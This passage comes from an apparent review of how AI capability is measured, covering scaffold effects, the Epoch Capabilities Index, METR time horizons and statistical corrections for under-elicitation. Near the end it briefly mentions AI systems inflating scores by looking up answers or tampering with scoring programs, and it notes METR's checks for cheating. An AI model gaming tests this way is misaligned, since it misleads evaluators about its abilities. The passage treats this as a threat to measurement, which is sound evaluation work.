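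Ndzomga offers two reasons to expect that models mostly keep their order. A scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, and scaffolds tuned to one maker's models may be a minority. The first reason is sound, but it applies only when the gap between the models is large.

Across the planning scaffolds in the GAIA experiment, the interaction had a standard deviation of about 4 points without the weakest model and about 10 with it. By a rough calculation, at 4 points, a model that is 15 points better on average would fall behind in fewer than 1% of new scaffolds, and a model that is 3 points better would fall behind in about 30%. At 10 points, the figures are about 14% and 42%. A leaderboard with a wide range of models can therefore have a stable order overall while the order at the top depends on the scaffold. Starace concludes that a comparison of two models in different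 scaffolds is close to uninterpretable, which is fair for models a few points apart but too strong for models 40 points apart.

Small experiments add little to this. In the fifteen-task test from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, which is a shared effect. A single model's score differed by up to four tasks between scaffolds, but the difference between the best and worst scaffold was not statistically significant for any model.

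Scaffold effects may also be shrinking. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists SWE-bench scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The Opus range is also narrower in log-odds, at about 0.2 compared with 0.8. But it covers only three scaffolds, while the Sonnet range covers at least six, and a range tends to widen as more values are included.

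Training could have the same effect. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes robust performance across several scaffolds and attributes it to training data with varied tools and formats. If other developers train their models this way, V_MA should fall. Results for one model cannot show such a fall, though, because the interaction is a difference between models in how scaffolds affect them.

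The additive model can succeed even though it omits interactions between model and scaffold. Ge and colleagues measured how well it separates successful runs from failed ones, which depends mostly on knowing which tasks are hard. In the pooled HAL analysis, benchmarks and tasks account for about 60% of the variance, while the two model-scaffold interactions, one general and one benchmark-specific, account for about 2.4%. Omitting them hardly affects predictions of whether a run will succeed. They matter more for ranking models on a single benchmark in a single scaffold, because differences between models account for only 3.2% of the variance, and the omitted variance is three-quarters as large as that.

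## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a pooled estimate over time

Pooling results over several years is also difficult because few benchmarks stay useful for that long. GPT-2 is much more capable than GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and recent models get nearly everything right on many older tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, covers the whole period by linking benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

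### One scale for models and benchmarks

The index gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

This is the Rasch curve with an added slope. Ho and colleagues fit it to average scores on whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

They used least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values, to fit 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible model–benchmark pairs had no score. The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Some scores come from Epoch's own runs, and others from public leaderboards and developers' reports.

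Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit in which scores scatter around the curve following a beta distribution, which keeps them between 0 and 100%. Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ_b, and the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches either end. The slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, so the estimates for a benchmark with few scores draw on data from the others. The capabilities have flat priors, so there is no partial pooling between models. Even when a new model has only four usable scores, the minimum, its release date and the capabilities of related models don't inform its estimate.

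The scores alone do not determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

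The error bars in the original paper showed how far a model's capability could move before the fit worsened by 5%, so they did not express probabilities. Epoch now reports 90% credible intervals. The two anchor models have no intervals, by definition, and the intervals for other models widen with distance from the anchors. In Epoch AI's September 2026 list, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6 (148.6 to 150.8) and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8).

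Because Epoch AI estimates all the index values jointly, a model's value can change without anyone retesting it. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. In the September 2026 list, GPT-5.2 is ahead, with 153.3 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1.

### What a saturated benchmark can measure

A benchmark works like a sensor with a limited range. To convert noise in a score into uncertainty about capability, we can divide it by the steepness of the curve at that point:

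uncertainty in C_m ≈ noise in the score / (α_b × score × (1 − score))

Epoch's documentation compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML with a slope of 0.08. A model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. Suppose the noise in each benchmark's scores is 5 percentage points in the middle of the score range and shrinks towards the ends, as Epoch assumes.

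| Capability above difficulty | Score, slope 0.21 | Uncertainty (index points) | Score, slope 0.08 | Uncertainty (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 14 | 95% | 2.2 | 75% | 2.9 |
| 22 | 99% | 4.8 | 85% | 3.5 |

The steep benchmark is much more informative than the shallow one for models near its difficulty, but less informative for very capable models. If the noise stayed at 5 points instead of shrinking, the uncertainty at 95% on the steep benchmark would be about 5 index points.

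Errors in a benchmark's official answers make saturation harder to recognise, because they keep models from reaching 100%. Epoch rescales scores where it knows the error rate, which was 43% for the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath. It also excludes any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

By contrast, nearly all models score close to zero on very hard new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are.

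### The best score under any setting

If a model has several scores on one benchmark, Epoch keeps the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Epoch's examples of settings that can differ between these scores are thinking effort and inference provider (the company whose servers run the model). The same rule would keep only the best score if a leaderboard lists a model in several scaffolds.

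Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a model has five equally good settings, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest score will be about 2.3 percentage points too high on average. Near the middle of the range, that error corresponds to 0.4 index points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and 1.2 on one with a slope of 0.08. This is small compared with a year's progress but enough to reorder nearly tied models.

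The statistical model has no term for the scaffold, so scaffold effects end up in other terms. If every model ran in the same weak scaffold, the benchmark would look harder, and D_b would absorb the effect. If scaffolds varied haphazardly from score to score, σ_b would grow and the benchmark would get less weight. But if a laboratory's own scaffold raised its model's scores on many benchmarks, most of the effect would go into C_m, the quantity the index is supposed to measure.

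Adding benchmarks doesn't fix this last problem, because they share the error, just as the climate models share a bias. A scaffold gain of 10 percentage points near the middle of the range corresponds to about 2 index points if the slope is 0.21 and 5 if it is 0.08.

Related benchmarks create a similar problem. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without adding any information. The current collection includes two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, a test of computer use. A model that is unusually good at ARC-AGI's puzzles can therefore get credit for that twice.

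Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, but Ho and colleagues say that scores from outside sources generally do not come from the same scaffold for every model. Epoch has found that its results can differ from others' on the same benchmark. It attributes this to evaluation settings, but often cannot trace the exact cause because the others did not report their prompt or sampling temperature.

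### The speed-up of 2024

Unlike the wind model, the index has no equation for change over time. Epoch first estimates capabilities without using release dates, then fits a trend to them. This makes steady growth a finding rather than an assumption, but the trend fit can ignore the uncertainty in the capability estimates. Epoch used unweighted least squares to compare trends, so the original GPT-4, whose interval in the September list is 9 points wide, got the same weight as a model whose interval is 2 points wide.

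Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the trend of the best models and found one in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 a year on their original scale before then and by 0.689 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. On the current scale, Epoch AI puts the rates at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. It also warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the earlier rate depends partly on them.

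This detection method often gives false positives. In simulations where the rate of progress doubled, it usually detected the change within two or three months, but in simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which should then be checked against other evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to early data and measured how well each predicted the following six months. The trends included a straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential and a hyperbola. The analysis covered four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the length of task that models can complete, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML.

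On the first three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and another to the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This held whether Epoch used only record-setting models or all the main releases from three laboratories, so it is better evidence than the bend in April 2024 alone. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch could not determine which shape was right. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

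By September, Epoch estimated that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Growth of 14 points a year from Fable 5's 162.5 in June would have led to a score of about 168 by then. A single model 6 points above that projection may be the start of a faster trend or an exception.

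### Scaffolds that improve every year

If scaffolds improve too, they account for some of the measured progress. Suppose models improve by 6 index points a year, scaffolds add another 4, and each model runs only in the best scaffold of its own year.

| Model released in | In the scaffold of its year | All in the 2026 scaffold | Only the 2024 model rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140 | 148 | 148 |
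| 2025 | 150 | 154 | 150 |
| 2026 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Apparent progress per year | 10 | 6 | 2, then 10 |

The first set of results shows 10 points of progress a year, of which 4 come from scaffolds. The scaffolds' share can't be determined from those results alone, but rerunning the old models in the new scaffold would show it.

Rerunning only some of the models can be worse than rerunning none. Because the index keeps each model's highest score, the 2024 model moves up to 148 while the 2025 model stays at 150. Progress then seems to speed up fivefold, even though models and scaffolds both improved at a constant rate.

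Reruns also give no single estimate of how much progress came from the models if newer scaffolds suit newer models. Suppose the 2026 model leads the 2024 model by 12 points in the old scaffold, and switching to the 2026 scaffold adds 3 points to the 2024 model's score and 8 to the 2026 model's. The lead in the new scaffold is then 17 points. Total progress is 20 points, and the models account for either 12 or 17 of them, depending on which scaffold the analyst takes as the standard.

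Scaffolds probably do not explain the whole acceleration of 2024. The mathematics index in Epoch's April comparison also accelerated, and it relies largely on tests that Epoch ran itself. WeirdML, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not accelerate. Epoch suggests that laboratories have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Better tools and scaffolds may also have produced part of the acceleration elsewhere, which would help explain the difference. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

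The remaining "model progress" still combines several changes. Over the same few months, laboratories started using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and let models write much longer reasoning before they answered. The extra reasoning counts as model progress here because reasoning effort is part of the definition of a model. An analyst who treats reasoning effort as an elicitation setting would get a slower trend from the same scores.

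### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to compute its own index. That index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the two indices are not directly comparable, even though their scales look similar.

Anthropic has used its version of the index to look for acceleration, but the result depends heavily on where the analyst puts the bend in the trend line. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a bend at Claude Opus 4.5 gave an increase from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9 times), while a bend at the next model, Opus 4.6, gave an increase from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.3 times). The 4.3-fold increase comes almost entirely from one jump between two models released two months apart. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was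 only 1 point above the old trend.

The internal index was also part of a debate about how to pace AI development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on this loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

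Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, these are that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, that laboratories can shift it by changing how they train or evaluate, and that a limit on it could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

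Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. The table gives them with Epoch's values from September for comparison.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is well below o3 on both indices.

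The two indices agree to within 2 points on these older models, partly because they share public data. They differ more on the newest ones. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, quotes 179.4 for Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index, against Epoch's 174, and notes that Kaplan's post mentions an unreleased model at 186.3.

Loss has the advantage that measuring it requires no scaffold. But loss and the index speed up at different times, so it would be a mistake to treat them as two measurements of one quantity, like the satellite and the NCEP map. OpenAI's loss fell slowly from 2022 to 2025, even while the index accelerated. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that it has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026. The index showed no comparable change up to the summer of 2026.

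Each laboratory also measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared, not their levels. Kaplan proposes tracking general capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Is one dimension enough?

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Epoch AI defends this assumption by citing correlations between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

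These correlations are weaker support than they seem, because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose each of two benchmark scores is the sum of general progress over time, which both share and which has a variance of 3, and an unrelated skill specific to that benchmark, with a variance of 1. The scores then have a correlation of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 across all models, but zero among models released on the same day. Epoch acknowledges this and notes that rankings might differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

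Ho and colleagues found such disagreements in their own fit. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, using essentially the same data, in which two dimensions explained most of the variation. One was general capability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

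They reply that one number still predicts most scores well, explaining 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. That is good enough for tracking progress over several years, when general capability changes a great deal. It is much less reliable for ranking two current models a few points apart, since their order may depend on how many coding benchmarks are in the collection. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field, and it now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

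### A scale without a fixed unit

Another objection concerns Epoch AI's description of the scale as linear, which means that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the data cannot support this. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes from the assumed curve.

The logistic curve, for example, makes the step from 88% to 95% on a benchmark 0.96 times as large as the step from 50% to 73%. A curve based on the normal distribution has a similar S shape and might fit about as well, but it makes the ratio 0.77. Lewis concedes that this is a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so charts of the two look much the same.

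The more serious worry is that benchmark designers choose tasks that separate the models of the day. Around 2024, many new benchmarks appeared for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The same specialised skills would then raise scores on more and more benchmarks and appear in the statistical model as general capability. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which fits this explanation, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

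Steeper slopes alone would not create a false acceleration, because the fit estimates each benchmark's slope. As Lewis acknowledges, the mathematics can separate better models from steeper benchmarks, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

The mathematics index accelerated without any shift between subjects, which partly answers Lewis. Lewis replies that the index's newer tests also have steeper slopes than its oldest one. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, as Lewis's explanation would predict. But Epoch's explanation, that laboratories had not trained for WeirdML's restricted conditions, predicts the same result, so WeirdML doesn't show which is right.

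The missing unit also matters less if the change in 2024 was sudden. A smooth change of unit can bend a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sharp corner or change the ratio between the slopes immediately on either side of one. If the slope suddenly doubled in April 2024, it would therefore double in any smoothly related unit. A gradual acceleration could disappear, because some smooth change of unit can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line. Epoch's April comparison could not rule out the gradual curves.

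As a possible fix, Lewis considers selecting benchmarks that all have the same slope. One index point would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every benchmark. But the unit would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and a model whose odds have doubled isn't necessarily twice as good at the work those questions represent.

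## Time horizons and elicitation that falls short

The evaluation group METR measures ability in human working time, which has a plainer meaning than an index point. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

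METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds because the same model might reach a longer horizon with a better set-up. Most statistical models for pooling scores instead assume that a set-up is as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

### From task lengths to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length t. If nobody has a usable time, an expert estimates one. The chance p that a model succeeds then follows

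ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is a slope that METR estimates for each model. This is a Rasch curve with a slope, except that a task's difficulty comes from human times instead of model results.

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, close to what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, a model succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 1.2 hours.

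The curve doesn't show the large variation in success between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 11 hours and 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solves most of the tasks and few of them are long. METR (2026) had expanded its task collection to 228 in January, including 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of those had measured human completion times.

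In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update added much longer tasks and put the time horizons of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a human working week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress.

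The interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. It accounts for chance and the choice of tasks, but not the choice of statistical model. In a March review of its own method, METR (2026) tried many alternatives and found that most lowered its estimates of recent horizons. In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found one change that raises them.

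| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12.0 to 7.2 hours |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Take account of failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

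The logistic curve causes part of the problem. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few silly failures there make the fitted slope shallower and raise the horizon. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

METR's time horizons are lower bounds only in the sense that better elicitation could lengthen them. Other errors could make a published horizon too long. The trend is steadier than the individual horizons, and ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

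### One scaffold for each model

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks. Its staff use this set to choose a scaffold, such as ReAct, Claude Code, Codex or METR's own Triframe, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set and check whether it cheated and whether it had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

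Starace reports that two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning went into two of the models in the original time-horizon paper, and less went into the others. The paper's appendix acknowledges that good elicitation can make a very large difference. If the extra tuning helped, the results overstate how strong those two models are relative to the rest.

METR's bootstrap can't account for this, because it redraws tasks and attempts but not scaffolds. The effect on a horizon could be large. Suppose a better scaffold would raise a model from 50% to 60% on 12-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon would become

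12 × e^(0.405 / 0.6) = 23.6 hours

where 0.405 is the log-odds of 60%. A gain of 10 percentage points thus almost doubles the horizon, which is about as much as 3.6 months of progress. The shallower the slope, the greater the change.

Task difficulty also rises unevenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 26 models with a flexible curve in place of the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the flat part of the curve, a small improvement in elicitation could make a horizon several times longer.

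Showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound on its abilities, though a lower bound can be enough to show that it is dangerous. In June, METR (2026) tried to find an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not set an upper bound from the results. Drawing also on the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects.

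### Gains from trying harder

The clearest measured gain from elicitation comes from a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, which Starace cites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation, so an evaluator who used only low elicitation would have understated what the model could do by nearly half. Starace's own experiment on GAIA found gaps of up to 28 points between scaffolds, partly because the scaffolds had different tools.

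More attempts help too, though by less than one might expect, as GPT-5.6 Sol's SRE-Bench results showed. METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough estimate of the limit. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on each of the third of tasks with mixed results, it would solve half of all the tasks with one attempt, 66% with six, and only two-thirds with unlimited attempts, because it fails the remaining tasks every time. Extra attempts also help only if the user can tell which one succeeded.

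Evaluators can tell whether a token budget is too small by checking whether success is still rising when the budget runs out. If it is, the score understates what the model would do with more tokens. A larger budget doesn't always help, so evaluators have to test several. Fable 5.1, for example, scored lower on FrontierCode at high effort.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, multiply such gains together as an illustration. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine losses for weaker reasoning, tools, scaffolding and so on, which leaves about 12% of frontier performance. This figure is not an estimate of a typical shortfall, because four of the nine factors also involve a change of model, as they point out, and the factor for tools compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o in the same scaffold. The settings also interact, since a model can make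 up for a missing tool by reasoning longer.

A proper elicitation experiment changes one setting at a time, holds the model and tasks fixed, and keeps the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. The UK AI Security Institute published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. The stated purpose of its *Science of Evaluations* series is to calibrate assessments of AI risk.

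### Older models in published research

Pooled results from academic papers are also biased downward, because the papers often test models that are no longer the best. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They found 18,574 and could read 4,766 of them in full. For each paper, they calculated how far the strongest model tested was behind the best public model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

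The median gap was 10.45 index points, slightly below the 10.85 in an earlier version of the audit. The best models have improved by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so the gap equals roughly eight months of progress. The gap was also growing by about 4 points a year. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older.

The size of the gap depends heavily on guesses about when the tests took place. Most papers don't say, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. A team that ran its tests a year before publication would appear to have ignored six months of new models. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful in choosing models, so the true median for all papers could lie between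 this figure and the audit's overall estimate. The audit also counts papers that say only "ChatGPT" as using GPT-3.5. Assigning versions by date instead lowers the overall median to about 9.

A second audit, using a different measure, also found a growing lag. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 11,628 records and measures the time from a model's release to a paper's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months).

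Neither audit measures how far elicitation falls short for a given model. A paper that tested last year's model well would have a gap, while one that tested this year's model badly would not. The findings on reporting are more useful here, because an analyst can't adjust for a setting that a paper leaves out or find comparable papers in which it differs. Only 21.2% of the full papers that tested reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on.

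### When errors go one way

Suppose an AI model scores 40%, 42%, 44% and 70% under four set-ups, with chance errors of around 2 points. A statistical model with set-up effects centred on zero would put the AI's ability near the average of 49% and treat the fourth set-up as unusually favourable. That is a reasonable estimate of how the AI will do in an ordinary set-up, but it is far too low as an estimate of what the AI could do, because it has already solved about 70% of the tasks.

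Let capability mean the highest success rate that a model could reach in any set-up within a stated budget. The budget has to be part of the definition, since four attempts can achieve more than one. Then

score = capability + noise − shortfall

where noise can be positive or negative but shortfall is never below zero.

Economists use this equation for firms. Weather can raise or lower a farm's output, but inefficiency can only reduce it below what its land and labour could produce. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, gave the noise a normal distribution and the inefficiency a half-normal one, which is a normal curve centred on zero with its negative half folded onto the positive side. The mixed models of Keller and colleagues and of Hardy and colleagues instead centre their random effects on zero, and METR's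 curve has no term for elicitation.

If the shortfall is half-normal with a scale of 10 points, its mean is

10 × √(2/π) = 8.0 points

Averaging more set-ups makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate converges on a value 8 points below the model's capability. The set-ups share a bias, as the climate models did, but here the analyst knows its direction.

The obvious alternative is to take the best score, as Epoch AI does for its index, but that selects for luck. With five equally good set-ups, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations of the noise too high. When set-ups also differ in shortfall, the two errors partly cancel. With a shortfall scale of 10 points, the average errors are:

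| Standard deviation of the noise | Average of any number of set-ups | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| 5 | −8.0 | +0.6 | +5.0 |
| 10 | −8.0 | +5.4 | +13.1 |

The best score from five set-ups is nearly right by coincidence when the noise is 5 points. With more set-ups or noisier scores, it becomes much too high, and the analyst needs to know both scales to correct it.

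METR's division into development and test tasks avoids the problem more simply. An evaluator picks the best set-up on the development tasks and reports its score on the test tasks, so luck in the selection doesn't inflate the reported score. That score is still too low on average, by however much the chosen set-up falls short of full elicitation. Apart from ordinary sampling error, it is therefore a lower bound, and a closer one than the average across set-ups.

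If elicitation understates every model's capability by the same amount, it doesn't change their ranking, but it does bias comparisons with a safety threshold. The ranking is biased too if one laboratory tuned its own model for weeks and ran its competitors' models in a default scaffold.

### Estimating the shortfall from the scores

A stochastic frontier model can in principle separate shortfall from noise, because shortfall makes the distribution of scores lopsided, with most set-ups scoring fairly close to the AI model's capability and a few scoring much worse. With a noise standard deviation of 5 and a shortfall scale of 10, the scores have a variance of 25 + 36 = 61 and a skewness of about −0.45. (Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative for one with a long lower tail.) The analyst can estimate the two scales from the variance and skewness, then add the mean shortfall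 to the average score to estimate capability.

This takes far more set-ups than anyone usually has. The sampling error of skewness is roughly √(6/n) for n scores, or 0.55 for 20 set-ups, which is larger than the skewness itself. Detecting the skewness reliably would take more than a hundred set-ups. In smaller samples, the scores are often skewed the other way by chance. The fitted shortfall is then zero, much as the fitted measurement error fell to zero in the ecologists' simulations.

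Pooling across models would help if their shortfalls came from one distribution. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, the analysis would also have to estimate each model's capability from an average of only three scaffolds.

Even unlimited data would not reveal a shortfall that every set-up shares. If a model's capability and its shortfall in every set-up were both 15 points higher, all the expected scores would stay the same. The half-normal distribution handles this by assuming that small shortfalls are the most common. That assumption may be fair for a model that many skilled teams have tuned for a year, but it is hard to defend for a model released last week.

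The equation can also fail when a system scores above its capability by finding the answers online or tampering with the scoring program. A frontier model would wrongly treat that score as the best elicitation so far. This is one reason METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand before they fit the curve. Opus 4.6 had a lower horizon on private tasks, and METR traced the difference mostly to a few public optimisation tasks. Leaked answers could cause such a difference, but the scores on those tasks seemed legitimate, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

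### What repeated attempts can reveal

Ecologists have a similar problem with animals that are hard to find. Seeing a frog proves that the pond has frogs, but not seeing one proves little. If an observer sees the species on 30% of visits to a pond where it lives, five independent visits will all miss it with probability

0.7^5 = 0.17

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, showed how to correct for such misses with repeat visits. Let ψ be the share of sites where the species lives and d the chance of seeing it there on one visit. After K visits, the chance that a site has no sightings is

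(1 − ψ) + ψ(1 − d)^K

The first term is for sites without the animal, and the second for sites where everyone missed it.

Suppose observers visit many ponds five times each and see the frog at least once at 50% of them. Those ponds average 1.8 sightings each, which is what a detection chance of 0.3 per visit would produce. At that rate, observers see the frog at only 83% of the ponds where it lives, so the corrected estimate of ψ, the share of ponds with frogs, is 0.50 / 0.83 = 0.60. A pond with no sightings still has about a 20% chance of containing frogs.

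In an AI evaluation, the ponds are tasks, the visits are runs, and the frog is the ability to solve the task. With six runs per task, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all six runs 53% of the time. So GPT-5 may occasionally be able to solve some of the tasks it always failed. Its rare successes on other tasks help to estimate how many such tasks there are.

The correction relies on the detection chance being the same everywhere, or varying in a known way. Suppose an evaluator runs each task twice, and the model passes 15% of tasks both times, 30% once and 55% never. These results fit a model that can solve 60% of the tasks and succeeds on half its attempts at them. They fit equally well if the model can solve every task, with a chance of success that averages 0.3 and has a standard deviation of 0.24 across tasks. More runs narrow the possibilities, but they can't rule out tasks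 with a very small chance of success.

Repeated runs, like repeated wildlife counts, also have to be independent. Two counts on the same foggy day can miss an animal for the same reason, just as six runs of a task that requires the web will all fail in a scaffold without a browser. Repeating the task under different scaffolds, tools and prompts is a better way to find an ability that one setup misses, although the success rate will differ between setups.

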